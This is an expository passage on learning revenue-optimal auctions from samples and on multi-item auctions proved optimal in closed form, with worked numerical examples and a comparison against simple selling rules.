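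For a single buyer, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality can bound how far a price chosen from a particular dataset falls short of the optimal revenue. With 1,000 sampled values between 0 and 1, the share of samples at or above a price is within 0.043 of the true probability that the buyer accepts it, and this holds for all prices at once with 95% confidence. Suppose the sample looks nearly uniform and the seller posts 1/2. That price earns at least 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.043), or about 0.229. Adding 0.043 to the acceptance rate at every price gives an upper limit of 0.272 on the optimal revenue. The seller therefore gets at least 84% of the optimum. The same data can be used to choose the price and to compute this guarantee, because the inequality covers every price.

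The calculation needs a ceiling on buyers' values. If the seller knew only that no buyer would pay more than 10, the upper limit would rise from 0.272 to 0.43, because the seller could not rule out from 1,000 samples that 4% of buyers would pay the full 10.

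## Theory for several items: guarantees when the optimal auction is not known

With one item, Myerson's theorem gives the form of the optimal auction, so a seller needs data only to estimate the virtual values. There is no such theorem for several items. Even for a single buyer, the optimal auction may have to sell lotteries (chances of getting an item), and its menu may be infinitely long. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, point out that no known low-dimensional class of auctions always contains a nearly optimal one, even if all values are independent. The seller therefore cannot just search a small family of auctions, as it can with one item.

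Deliberately underestimating values, as the single-item algorithm of Guo and colleagues does, also fails with several items. It is safe with one item because higher values never lower the optimal revenue. Teng and Wang (2025), in *Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer*, give a two-item counterexample. A unit-demand buyer values item A at 0.5, and item B at 1 or 0 with equal probability. Prices of 0.5 for A and 1 for B earn 0.75 if she settles ties in the seller's favour, because she buys B when she values it and A otherwise. If her value for A rises to 0.6 with probability 0.1, then in those cases she always buys A, because it leaves her a surplus and B does not. Revenue falls to 0.725, and no other auction earns more, so the optimal revenue falls even though the buyer's values have risen.

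In this section, k is the number of bidders, n the number of items and m the number of samples.

### A lottery for every sampled buyer

Lotteries also make it easy to overfit. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Dughmi, Han and Nisan, 2014) shows this with a family of distributions. In one case, a unit-demand buyer chooses among 1,000 items. Each item is independently worth 1 to her with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.0001, and otherwise nothing. A price of 1 on every item earns almost exactly 1, since she nearly always values at least one item.

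Empirical revenue maximisation can find an auction that looks better on the sample. This auction prices every item at 2. For each sampled buyer who values no item at 2, it also offers a lottery, priced at 1, that gives her a random one of the 100 or so items she values. She is certain to get an item worth 1 to her, so she pays 1. Sampled buyers who value an item at 2 pay 2 for it, because lotteries designed for other buyers are worth little to them. The auction therefore collects every sampled buyer's full value, about 1.1 on average.

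A new buyer would pay for one of these lotteries only if she valued all of its items, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10^100. Only new buyers who value an item at 2 pay anything, so the true revenue is about 0.19.

### Counting the auctions that could come out

Gonczarowski and Weinberg found a way to avoid this kind of overfitting when all values are independent, across items as well as bidders, and lie between 0 and a known ceiling H. Their algorithm has four steps:

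1. Round every sampled value down to a multiple of a small number ε.
2. For each bidder and item, treat the rounded samples as the distribution of that value, and combine these distributions as independent.
3. Find the optimal BIC auction for the combined distribution.
4. When real bids arrive, round them down and run that auction on them.

The second step removes the incentive to tailor lotteries to sampled buyers. It creates new buyers by combining values from different samples, such as one buyer's value for the first item and another's for the second. With 100 sampled buyers and 1,000 items, this gives up to 100^1000 different buyers, and a lottery tailored to one sampled buyer suits almost none of the others.

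The proof counts how many different auctions step 3 could produce, without describing what they look like. There are about H/ε possible rounded values, and each can appear between 0 and m times in a set of m samples. With k bidders and n items, step 3 can therefore receive at most (m + 1)^(knH/ε) different inputs and produce at most that many auctions. For any fixed auction, the probability that the sample gives a misleading revenue figure falls exponentially as m grows.

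With two bidders, two items and ten possible rounded values, the limit is (m + 1)^40. Doubling m multiplies this limit by about 10^12, but roughly squares the small probability that the sample is misleading about any given auction. Once m is large enough, every auction that step 3 could produce probably earns nearly the same on the sampled distribution as on the true one.

This rules out overfitting, but the seller also needs to know that the auction is nearly optimal. The optimal auction is not among those counted, because it is designed for the true distribution. Gonczarowski and Weinberg therefore add one more auction to the count. This auction takes rounded bids, replaces each with a random value that would have been rounded to the same number, and runs the optimal auction on the result. The seller could not build it without knowing the true distribution, but the exponential bound still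 applies because the auction does not depend on the sample.

The rest of the argument resembles the one for a single price. The added auction is nearly optimal on the true distribution, so it earns nearly as much on the sampled one. The auction from step 3 is the best for the sampled distribution, so it earns about as much there or more. It therefore earns nearly the optimal revenue on the true distribution, even though nobody knows the optimum.

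Truthfulness needs a separate check because an auction that is BIC for the sampled distribution may not be BIC for the true one. The proof applies the same kind of bound to a bidder's average utility for every combination of true and reported values. The number of combinations does not depend on m, so polynomially many samples are still enough.

The resulting auction is always individually rational, but how truthful it is depends on the setting:

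- With several bidders and several items, it is approximately BIC. A bidder can gain at most a small amount η on average by misreporting if the others are truthful. The benchmark is the best auction that meets this same condition, whose revenue exceeds that of the best BIC auction by at most 2k√(nHη) for additive or unit-demand bidders.
- With one bidder, a small change to the prices makes the auction exactly truthful. BIC and DSIC are the same condition in this case.
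- With one item, the auction is exactly DSIC.

The known method for making the multi-bidder auction exactly BIC would require a number of samples exponential in the number of items. Gonczarowski and Weinberg leave open whether polynomially many are enough.

The number of samples their theorem requires is polynomial but enormous. It grows like (knH/ε)³, up to logarithmic factors, while the bound on the revenue gap shrinks only with √ε, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as many samples. For two additive bidders and two items with values up to 1, their explicit formula requires about 2 × 10^18 samples to guarantee a gap below 0.1. They chose generality over tight bounds, so this figure is a poor guide to how much data a seller would need.

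The theorem also concerns how much data is needed, not how long the computation takes. Step 3 assumes an oracle that finds the optimal auction for any finite distribution. Gonczarowski and Weinberg knew of no efficient algorithm for this, but one would make their whole procedure efficient. If step 3 instead uses an algorithm that guarantees only a fixed fraction of the optimal revenue, the learned auction earns nearly that fraction.

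### The best auction in a chosen class

A seller can avoid the oracle by committing in advance to a simpler kind of auction, such as one that sets a price for each item. The guarantee is then relative to the best auction of that kind. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2016), in *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design*, base such guarantees on uniform convergence, which means that every auction in the class has average revenue on the sample close to its expected revenue. As with a single price, the auction that earns the most on the sample then has expected revenue close to that of the best in the class. If the program finds an auction that falls short of the highest sample revenue by some amount, the bound on this gap grows by that amount. The guarantees hold however the values are correlated.

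The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the class of auctions is. An affine maximiser auction multiplies each bidder's values by a weight, adds a bonus to some allocations, and chooses the allocation with the highest total. With five bidders and ten items, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, ways to hand out all the items. Balcan and colleagues prove that if each allocation can have its own bonus, uniform convergence requires a number of samples at least proportional to k^n. If the seller can add a bonus only when one bidder gets everything, the number of samples needed depends on the largest possible revenue and the desired accuracy, but not otherwise on the number of bidders or items.

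Pseudo-dimension measures this flexibility, and we can work it out by hand for a single posted price. Take a buyer with value 0.5 and a revenue target of 0.2, and another with value 0.8 and a target of 0.4. Prices from 0.2 to 0.5 meet the first target, and prices from 0.4 to 0.8 meet the second. A price of 0.45 meets both, 0.3 only the first, 0.7 only the second, and 0.9 neither. Since every combination is possible, the pseudo-dimension is at least 2. Three buyers would require eight combinations, but three intervals have only six endpoints, which divide the possible prices into at most seven groups. The pseudo-dimension is therefore exactly 2.

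*A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2017) extends this reasoning to many kinds of multi-item auction. Consider a unit-demand buyer with values 0.6 and 0.8 who faces prices p₁ and p₂. The lines p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.8 and p₂ − p₁ = 0.2 separate the price pairs at which she buys the first item, the second or nothing. Within each region, revenue is the price of the item she buys. Setting a revenue target for each buyer adds at most two lines per buyer, so 100 buyers produce at most 500 lines, which cut the plane into at most 125,251 regions. That is too few to produce all 2^100 combinations of met and missed targets, so the pseudo-dimension is below 100.

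If revenue is linear in the auction's parameters within each region, the pseudo-dimension grows only a little faster than the number of parameters. For a menu of ℓ lotteries over n items, offered to one additive or unit-demand buyer, Balcan and colleagues show that about U²ℓn/ε² samples are enough for an error of ε, where U is the largest possible profit. With 100 lotteries, ten items and an error of 5% of U, that is 400,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also give a method for choosing the complexity that best balances approximation error against estimation error.

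### Near the best in the class, far from the optimum

Suppose an additive buyer wants 100 items, and her values for them are independent and uniform on [0,1]. The best item prices are 1/2 each and earn 25 in total. A seller who learns each price from 100 samples loses about 0.005 per item on average, and so earns about 24.5, or 98% of what the best item prices earn.

But the buyer's total value for all the items is nearly always close to 50. If the seller offers them only as a bundle for 44.5, the buyer accepts about 97% of the time, and revenue is about 43.2. The learned item prices therefore earn at most 57% of the optimal revenue. More data could recover the missing 2% within the class, but not the rest of the gap.

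For some classes, theorists have proved that the best member earns at least a fixed fraction of the optimal revenue. *A Sample Complexity Measure with Applications to Learning Optimal Auctions* (Syrgkanis, 2017) uses such a result for one additive buyer with independent values, from whom the better of item pricing and bundle pricing always earns at least an eighth of the optimum. The learning part of the proof is short because, as with one item, only sampled values (or sampled totals, for a bundle) need to be tried as prices. With m samples and n items, that leaves at most m^n sets of item prices. The one-eighth guarantee comes from a separate theorem about the class, so more data does not improve it.

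Teng and Wang show that for one unit-demand buyer with independent values in [0,1] for n items, about n/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the revenue from the best item prices. Earlier bounds were about n²/ε² and n/ε⁴, although the second also covers optimal auctions with lotteries. With ten items and ε = 0.05, the three expressions give 4,000, 40,000 and 1.6 million samples.

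The upper bound holds despite the failure of revenue monotonicity described earlier, because Teng and Wang show that if the distributions of a buyer's values shift upwards only slightly, the revenue from any fixed set of prices falls only slightly. Revenue can still fall, as in the earlier drop from 0.75 to 0.725, but the size of the shift limits the loss.

The lower bound uses items that are each worth 1 with probability 0.5/n, 0.5 with probability 1/n, and otherwise nothing. For some randomly chosen items, a probability of ε/n moves from the value 1 to the value 0.5. The seller should price those items at 0.5, and each wrong price loses revenue proportional to ε/n, so the seller must identify a constant fraction of the altered items. This takes about n/ε² samples, because only about one sample in n shows a positive value for a given item, and the relevant probabilities differ by a relative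 amount of about ε.

If the seller can ask only whether a buyer would accept a given price for one item at a time, about n²/ε³ such queries are enough. Teng and Wang conjecture that this is also the minimum, but they prove it only for a simplified version of the problem.

The best item prices for this type of buyer always earn at least a third of the optimal revenue. A seller who earns 95% as much as the best item prices would is therefore guaranteed only about 32% of the optimal revenue, although the actual share may be much higher.

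### When item values are correlated

Gonczarowski and Weinberg's algorithm relies on recombining values from different samples. If buyers who want skis also tend to want ski boots, recombining the samples would create buyers who do not exist. Without independence, the seller would have to estimate a frequency for every combination of item values. With ten items and ten possible values for each, that means 10^10 frequencies per bidder, compared with 100 under independence.

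Dughmi and colleagues prove that no cleverer algorithm can solve this problem in general. Their construction has one unit-demand buyer, whose type is drawn from a long list. Each type likes a random third of the items and values them all equally, at a power of two from 2 to H. A value of 2^z has a probability of about 2^(−z), so high values are rare.

A seller who knows the list can offer each type of buyer a lottery over the items that type likes, priced at half the buyer's value for it. Two such random sets rarely overlap by half, so a buyer would not gain by choosing a lottery meant for another type. The seller then earns at least (log₂ H)/2. A seller who does not know which sets are on the list can earn only a small constant amount, because raising the price reduces sales in about the same proportion as it increases revenue per sale.

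Dughmi and colleagues prove that, for n items, an auction whose description takes at most 2^(n/400) bits earns at most a share of the optimum proportional to 1/log H. Any auction that earns much more must contain information about a huge number of sets. An auction learned from samples can be described by listing those samples, so the number of samples needed is also exponential in n. With 40,000 items and H = 2^60, every auction describable in 2^100 bits earns at most 3, while the optimal revenue is above 30.

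This example is artificial and needs both very many items and a very wide range of values. Dughmi and colleagues also show that charging the same price for every item, chosen from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to H, always earns at least about 1/(2 log₂ H) of the optimum, even with correlated values. For H = 1,000, that is about 5%. A seller can learn this price from a number of samples polynomial in H. The exponential barrier therefore applies to doing substantially better than this guarantee for every possible distribution.

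Real values probably have a simpler structure. *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis, 2019) gives the example of a buyer whose values for an umbrella, sunglasses, skis and a surfboard all depend on the state where she lives. The values are correlated but independent given her state, which the seller does not have to observe.

They describe such patterns with Bayesian networks and Markov random fields, two kinds of graphical model. In a Bayesian network, each value depends directly on at most d other variables. With 20 items and ten possible values for each, an arbitrary joint distribution has 10^20 probabilities. If each value depends directly on at most one other, 20 tables of at most 100 entries are enough. The number of samples needed to learn a nearly optimal auction is polynomial in the number of bidders and items, and exponential only in d. The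 result still assumes that different bidders' values are independent, and for continuous values it also requires a smoothness condition.

Brustle and colleagues separate the statistical problem from the design problem. They first estimate the distribution, then construct an auction that works for every distribution close to the estimate. The auction rounds bids to a grid, so even a small estimation error can matter, because two almost equal values can fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold and lead to different outcomes. They position the grid at random to make this unlikely. If the grid lines are 0.01 apart, two values that differ by 0.0001 are rounded differently only 1% of the time.

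The final auction is approximately BIC for several bidders and exactly truthful for one. The same construction works when the estimate comes from market research instead of samples, and it gives another proof of Gonczarowski and Weinberg's theorem. The guarantee does not contradict the lower bound of Dughmi and colleagues, because in their example d grows in proportion to the number of items. A seller who relies on it must assume that d is small.

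### What the theorem for neural auctions covers

Dütting and colleagues prove a generalisation bound for their network, RegretNet. They scale values so that no bundle is worth more than 1 to any bidder. With probability at least 1 − δ, two inequalities hold for every individually rational auction in the class:

true revenue ≥ sample revenue − 2kΔ − Ck√(log(1/δ)/m)

true regret ≤ sample regret + 2Δ + C′√(log(1/δ)/m)

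Here regret is averaged over bidders, C and C′ are constants that do not depend on the distribution, and Δ measures the flexibility of the class relative to the sample size. For RegretNet with additive or unit-demand bidders, Δ is at most a constant times

√(R·d·log(mW·max(K, kn))/m),

where R is the number of hidden layers, K the number of nodes in each, d now the total number of parameters, and W a limit on the sum of their absolute values. For a network of fixed size, Δ goes to zero as the sample grows.

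The bound is too loose to certify the auctions in the experiments. For two bidders and two items, an allocation network and a payment network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes each have about 22,000 parameters together. With 640,000 training profiles, the term 2kΔ is about 1.05, even with the unknown constant set to 1 and the logarithm omitted. RegretNet's revenue for uniform values is about 0.44 on the same scale, so the bound does not rule out a true revenue of zero. A test on 10,000 fresh profiles estimates the revenue far more precisely.

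Neither inequality involves the optimal revenue. An auction that never sells anything has zero revenue and zero regret on every sample and every distribution, so it satisfies both. To bound RegretNet's revenue gap, one would also have to prove that some network of the chosen size is nearly optimal and that training finds one about as good. Dütting and colleagues prove neither. Gonczarowski and Weinberg can bound the gap because they assume an oracle that finds the optimal auction for a given distribution, and finding that auction is essentially the problem RegretNet is meant to solve.

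## The optimal auctions known in closed form

For a few value distributions, theorists have derived a multi-item auction by hand and proved it optimal. In these cases, a learned auction's revenue gap is the optimal revenue minus its own. Most of these cases have a single bidder, so the auction is a menu from which she picks the entry that leaves her the most surplus.

### One additive bidder and two uniform items

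The standard test case has one additive bidder whose values for two items are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Manelli and Vincent solved it in 2006. In the optimal menu, either item alone costs 2/3, and both together cost (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862. A bidder who buys one item can therefore add the other for about 0.195.

| She buys | When | Probability | Contribution to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
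| Nothing | Both values are below 2/3 and x + y is below 0.862 | 0.333 | 0 |
| One item | One value is at least 2/3 and the other is below 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| Both items | Both values are at least 0.195 and x + y is at least 0.862 | 0.536 | 0.462 |

The total is (12 + 2√2)/27, or about 0.549.

Selling the items separately for 1/2 each earns 0.500. Suppose the seller offers only the bundle, at a price p of at most 1. The bidder refuses with probability p²/2, so revenue is p − p³/2. The best price is √(2/3), about 0.816, which earns 0.544. The option to buy a single item therefore adds only 0.005, or 0.9% of the optimum. The gain is small because the option brings in some new buyers but lets others pay less. A bidder with values 0.75 and 0.02 would refuse either bundle price but pays 0.667 for the first item. A bidder with values 0.9 and 0.1 would have bought the bundle, but she prefers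 the first item alone and so pays less.

This leaves little room to tell a good learner from a simple rule. A learned auction that earns 99% of the optimum here does no better than a single well-chosen price. An estimate from 10,000 test profiles also has a standard error of about 0.004, almost as large as the margin. Running both auctions on the same profiles and averaging the difference in payments cancels much of the noise. The standard error of the difference is about 0.0017, so the margin is nearly three standard errors.

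Revenue also changes little near the optimal prices. A menu with prices of 0.70 and 0.85 earns 0.5486, 0.1% below the optimum. A network can therefore earn almost the optimal revenue with the wrong menu, so comparing the purchase regions is also useful.

### Why no other menu earns more

The proof describes an auction by the bidder's utility u(x, y), her surplus from the best menu entry when she values the two items at x and y. Her surplus from any one entry is each value times the probability of getting that item, added together, minus the price. This is linear in her values, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so u is convex. Its slopes in x and y are the probabilities that she gets the first and second items, so they lie between 0 and 1. Rochet proved the converse, that any non-negative convex function with slopes in this range is the utility from some truthful and individually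 rational auction. Searching over all auctions, including those with lotteries, is therefore the same as searching over these functions.

Her payment is the value of what she gets minus her utility. With one item, the payment is v·u′(v) − u(v), and integrating by parts gives

revenue = u(1) − 2 × (average of u).

For a posted price p, u(1) is 1 − p and the average of u is (1 − p)²/2, so the formula gives p(1 − p), as it should. With two items, the same step gives

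revenue = (average of u where x = 1) + (average of u where y = 1) − 3 × (average of u over the whole square).

Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, treat these weights as mass. One unit of positive mass lies on the right edge of the square, one unit lies on the top edge, and three units of negative mass are spread evenly over the square. They add a third positive unit at the corner (0, 0), which changes nothing because the optimal auction gives zero utility to a bidder who values neither item. The positive and negative mass now balance.

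Suppose we move the positive mass until it covers the negative mass. Moving a unit left or down lowers u by at most the distance moved, because no slope exceeds 1. Moving it right or up never lowers u, because u never falls as values rise. Spreading mass around its average position never lowers the integral of u over that mass, because u is convex. The total distance moved left and down is therefore an upper bound on the revenue of every auction.

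For Manelli and Vincent's menu, this bound equals the revenue:

- The region where the bidder buys nothing has area 1/3, so it holds one unit of negative mass. The unit at the corner covers it for free.
- In each region where she buys one item, the mass on the edge moves straight inwards over a strip 1/3 wide. The average distance is 1/6 and the strip is 0.195 long, so the cost is 0.0325 per region.
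- In the region where she buys both items, the mass on the two edges moves left and down, at a cost of 0.484.

The total is 0.549, so no auction can earn more.

The same accounting explains the bundle price p. *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions* (Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias, 2014) gives the argument in slightly different terms. The masses on the right and top edges each need a strip 1/3 wide to cover. The two strips overlap in a square of area 1/9, which has room for only one of the masses, so another 1/9 must come from the triangle between the lines x = 2/3, y = 2/3 and x + y = p. A right triangle with equal legs and an area of 1/9 has legs of length √2/3, so p = 4/3 − √2/3.

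Daskalakis and colleagues prove that for one additive bidder with a smooth density on a bounded range, the minimum transport cost equals the optimal revenue, so every optimal auction has a certificate of this kind. If the menu is finite, the transport never needs to cross from one purchase region to another, so one can test a candidate menu region by region. *On Optimal Mechanisms in the Two-Item Single-Buyer Unit-Demand Setting* (2017) reports that the utility function follows easily from a proposed auction, but finding the transport takes more work.

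### Other solved cases with one bidder

**Unequal uniform ranges.** Daskalakis and colleagues also solve a case where an additive bidder's values are uniform on [4,16] for the first item and on [4,7] for the second. The optimal menu has two entries: both items for 12, or the second item plus a 50% chance of the first for 8. A bidder with values 5 and 6.5 refuses the bundle, which is worth 11.5 to her, but buys the lottery, which is worth 9. A bidder with values 10 and 5 buys the bundle because it gives her a surplus of 3, compared with 2 from the lottery. The bidder buys the bundle with probability 2/3 and the lottery with probability 2/9, so expected revenue is 88/9, or about 9.78. Selling only the bundle at its best price earns 9.63, and selling the items separately earns 9.33.

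Proofs often ignore the requirement that u be convex, but that shortcut fails in this case because it gives a revenue figure that no truthful auction can reach. It works for two items uniform on [0,1], where the best function is convex anyway. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer* (2016) studies uniform values on more general ranges.

Suppose the buyer's values for the two goods are both uniform on [c, c+1]. Pavlov showed that selling only the bundle is optimal once c reaches about 0.077. With c = 1, the bundle costs 2.387 and earns 2.208, while selling the goods separately earns 2. *A Note on Selling Optimally Two Uniformly Distributed Goods* (2014) finds that for c up to 0.092, the best bundle price earns within 0.9% of an upper bound on revenue. The original case, c = 0, is therefore about as favourable to complicated menus as any in this family.

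Daskalakis and colleagues prove that for any number of items, selling only the bundle is optimal if c is large enough. But for any fixed c, it stops being optimal once there are enough items. Their condition shows that when c = 1, it is not optimal for four items. Bundling still loses little revenue when there are many items, because their total value is predictable, as in the earlier example with 100 items.

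**Values uniform on a triangle.** Haghpanah and Hartline studied when bundling is optimal without requiring independent values. In a simple example, two values x and y are uniform on the triangle where x + y is at most 1. The optimal auction sells only the bundle, at a price of 1/√3 (about 0.577), and earns 0.385. In the short transport proof, all the positive mass except the unit at the corner lies on the sloping edge and moves straight towards the corner until it reaches the line x + y = 0.577. The positive and negative mass balance along each ray.

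**Exponential and power-law values.** Daskalakis and colleagues extend the method to distributions with no upper limit, provided their tails fall fast enough. For two exponential values with rates λ₁ ≥ λ₂, the optimal menu contains the bundle and one lottery, which costs 2/λ₁ and gives the first item for certain and the second with probability λ₂/λ₁. If both rates are 1, the optimal menu is the bundle alone. Its price maximises p(1 + p)e^(−p), which gives the golden ratio, 1.618, and revenue of 0.840. Selling the items separately earns 0.736. For power-law densities 5/(1 + x)⁶ and 6/(1 + y)⁷, the optimum is again to sell only the bundle, at a price of 0.357.

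For a **unit-demand bidder**, who wants only one item, the optimal price list can be a single price for every item. *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025) covers any number of items whose values on [0,1] have distributions F(v) = v^α, where α may differ between items. The optimal price is (A + 1)^(−1/A), where A is the sum of the exponents. This price maximises the revenue p(1 − p^A), where p^A is the probability that she values every item below p. With two uniform items, Pavlov's case, A is 2, so the price is 0.577 and revenue is 0.385. These match the triangle's figures because the chance that she refuses is p² in both cases.

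A common price for both items is no longer optimal when values start well above zero. With two values uniform on [2,3], the best common price earns 2.113. Offering either item for 2.28, or a coin flip between them for 2.12, earns 2.133. A bidder who buys takes the coin flip unless she prefers one item strongly enough to pay 0.16 more to be sure of getting it.

### More than two uniform items

Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias generalise Manelli and Vincent's menu to m items with values uniform on [0,1]. In their straight-jacket auction, the price of a bundle depends only on how many items it contains. The seller sets the prices in order, from the smallest bundle up. The price for r items is the one at which a bidder who values the other items at zero buys something with probability r/(m + 1). With two items, the price is 2/3 for one and 0.862 for both.

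With three items, the prices for one, two and all three are 0.750, 1.146 and 1.226, so adding the third item to two costs only 0.079. Calculating revenue from the purchase regions gives 0.875, compared with 0.861 from the best bundle price alone and 0.750 from separate sale. The margin over the best bundle price is 1.7%, about twice that with two items, so three items make a slightly more demanding test. With five items, the bidder never buys exactly four, because all five cost no more than four.

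Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias prove that the auction is optimal for up to six items. Beyond two items, they show that a matching dual solution must exist without constructing it explicitly. They use a version of Hall's theorem, which says that a perfect matching exists unless some set has too few partners, and they rule out every such set for up to six items. They conjecture that the auction is optimal for any number of items, but this still appears to be open for seven or more.

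The conjecture has partial support. *Generalized permutahedra and optimal auctions* (Joswig, Klimm and Spitz, 2021) computes the straight-jacket auction's prices for up to 12 items, which shows that the auction at least exists in those cases. The paper also shows that, among auctions without lotteries in which equal-sized bundles cost the same and each extra item adds strictly less to the price than the one before, only the straight-jacket auction meets the known necessary conditions for optimality.

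Among auctions without lotteries, however, treating identical items alike is not always optimal. Joswig and colleagues cite an example with three items whose values are independent draws from the same distribution on 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6. The best price list charges 6 for any single item and 9 for all three, but 7 for two of the pairs and 8 for the third pair. It earns more than any list that treats the items symmetrically. A seller who also uses lotteries can treat the items alike by drawing at random which pair costs 8. Expected revenue stays the same because all three values have the same distribution. A learning method that builds in symmetry to learn from less data therefore loses revenue here only if it also rules out lotteries.

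### Infinite menus and falling revenue

Most of these menus are short, which makes the solved cases unrepresentative. Daskalakis and colleagues show that a small change of distribution can make every optimal auction need an infinite menu. Their example has two independent values with density 2(1 − v) on [0,1], so low values are more common than high ones. The bidder can buy both items for 0.5535, or buy one of a continuous range of lotteries that give one item for certain and a small chance of the other. For a bidder who values the first item at x, with x below about 0.062, the best lottery includes that item with probability 2/(4 − 5x)².

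The lotteries are nearly identical, though, with probabilities from 12.5% to 14.7% and prices from 0.5000 to 0.5007. About 6% of bidders choose one. The optimal revenue is 0.3311, and selling only the bundle at its best price earns 0.3309. A learner with a finite menu therefore loses almost no revenue, even though it can never represent the optimal auction exactly. Comparing revenue on this distribution cannot test whether a method handles complex menus.

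Optimal revenue can also fall when an additive bidder's values rise, as it did earlier for a unit-demand buyer. Hart and Reny found an example, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that its item values are independent. A smaller example with correlated values shows the mechanism:

| Probability | Values before | Values after |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 10% | 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 20% | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

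Before the change, the seller can charge 1 for the first item, 2 for the second and 5 for both. If the bidder settles ties in the seller's favour, revenue is 0.7 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.9. After the change, the middle type prefers the first item, which now leaves her a surplus of 1, so she pays 1 instead of 2. Revenue falls to 1.8, and no other menu earns more. The seller could charge the middle type more by selling her both items for 3, but the type with values 4 and 4 would then also pay 3 instead of 5, and revenue would fall to 1.6.

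With several items, the optimal revenue for one distribution is therefore not even a lower bound for a distribution with higher values.

### Several bidders with two possible values

With several bidders, the menu each one faces depends on what the others report, and the seller cannot promise the same item to two people. For years, the only explicit solutions with independent item values allowed just two possible values per item. Yao solved the two-item case in 2017. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (Mertzanidis and Terzoglou, 2025) extended this to any number of identically distributed bidders and items for BIC auctions, and *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) finds the optimal DSIC auction for the same setting. Both optimal revenues are therefore now explicit.

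In Liu and colleagues' auction, an item that some bidder reports at the high value goes to one of those bidders. The difficult part is what to do with the items that everyone reports at the low value. The auction offers these together to the bidder with the most items that only she reports at the high value. Let r be that number, c the number of items that everyone values low, and R the number of high values she would have among c + r items if each were drawn at random. Each all-low item then has the virtual value

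low − (high − low) × Pr(R > r) / (c × Pr(R = r)).

The seller sells the all-low items if this is positive and keeps them otherwise.

In an example with two bidders and two items, each value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If both bidders value both items at 1, then c = 2 and r = 0, and the virtual value is 1 − 0.75/(2 × 0.25) = −0.5, so the seller keeps both items. If both bidders value one item at 1 and only one bidder values the other at 2, then c = r = 1 and the virtual value is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so that bidder gets both items. Each item costs 2, but a bidder whose rival values neither item at 2 can buy both for 3. Expected revenue is 3.125, about 4% more than the exactly 3 that item-wise Myerson and bundled Myerson each earn.

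The margin depends on the probabilities. With two items, if the high value has probability 2/3 or more, the virtual value of an all-low item is never positive, so the optimal auction sells each item separately and only for 2. *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values* (2026) studies auctions of this type, which sell an item only at its highest possible value.

Explicit solutions are unlikely to extend to arbitrary finite lists of values. Liu and colleagues prove that computing the optimal revenue is #P-hard when the number of possible values is part of the input, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of problems such as subset sum. This holds even for a single bidder with many items, and even for two items with many bidders. The problem is hard even when the optimal auction is simple. In their single-bidder examples, the optimal auction sells a bundle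 at one of two known prices, and the difficulty is in working out which price earns more.

### Several bidders with continuous values

*Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, November 2026) gives the first closed-form optimum for several additive bidders with independent, identically distributed continuous values. It treats two bidders and two items, with all four values uniform on [c, c+1] and c at least 91/15 (about 6.07). The auction is optimal among all DSIC and ex post IR auctions, including those with lotteries. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem, including the revenue formula.

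The auction uses no lotteries. It gives each bidder one item if each bidder's value for her item exceeds her rival's by more than 1/3. Otherwise, the bidder with the higher total value for the two items gets both. A winner pays her rival's value for the item plus 1/3 if she gets one item, and her rival's total value if she gets both.

Suppose c = 10, one bidder values the two items at 10.9 and 10.1, and the other values them at 10.2 and 10.7. The first bidder has an advantage of 0.7 on the first item and the second has an advantage of 0.6 on the second item, so the auction splits the items. The first bidder pays 10.2 + 0.333 and the second pays 10.1 + 0.333, for a total of 20.97. If the auction had sold the items only as a bundle, the first bidder would have won and paid 20.9. The surcharge of 1/3 makes the auction split the items less often than an efficient auction would, but raises revenue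 when it does.

There is also a reserve price on the bundle, 2c + ε, where ε = (√(4c² + 6) − 2c)/3. If neither bidder's total exceeds it, the seller keeps both items. The optimal revenue is

2c + 637/810 + ε³/12 + 3ε⁵/40.

For c = 10 the optimal revenue is 20.786, of which the reserve contributes only about 0.00001. Bundled Myerson earns 20.767, and item-wise Myerson, which sells the items separately, earns 20.667. Separate sale's 99.4% share of the optimum is misleading, because any sensible auction collects at least 2c = 20. Above that floor, the optimum earns 0.786, the bundle 0.767 (97.5% of the optimum) and separate sale 0.667 (85%). A study that tests a learned auction on this case should report revenue above the floor.

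Okada and Mikami also solve a version for every c ≥ 0 in which the seller must always sell both items. The optimal auction is the same as before but without the reserve, and its revenue is 2c + 637/810. At c = 0 that is 0.786, less than the 0.833 that item-wise Myerson earns by sometimes keeping an item. Having to sell both items reduces revenue very little when values are high, but much more when they start at zero.

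The most common multi-bidder test case, two bidders and two items with values uniform on [0,1], therefore remains unsolved. Okada and Mikami put the best reported revenue from a truthful auction at about 0.876, achieved by the neural network GemNet. The flow-based dual of Jiang and colleagues gives an upper bound of 0.892. Okada and Mikami's formula for the auction with a reserve holds from c = 5/4 upwards, but they have not proved that the auction is optimal for c between 5/4 and 91/15. Below 5/4, the reserve interferes with the split allocations, and the menu needs a different structure. Solutions for more bidders, more items or other continuous distributions would also be new.

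### The solved cases side by side

The table gives the optimal revenue for the main cases and compares it with the better of two simple rules, selling the items separately and selling them only as a bundle, each at its best prices. Menu size excludes the option to buy nothing. With two bidders, it is the number of options one bidder sees after the other has reported, and the prices depend on that report.

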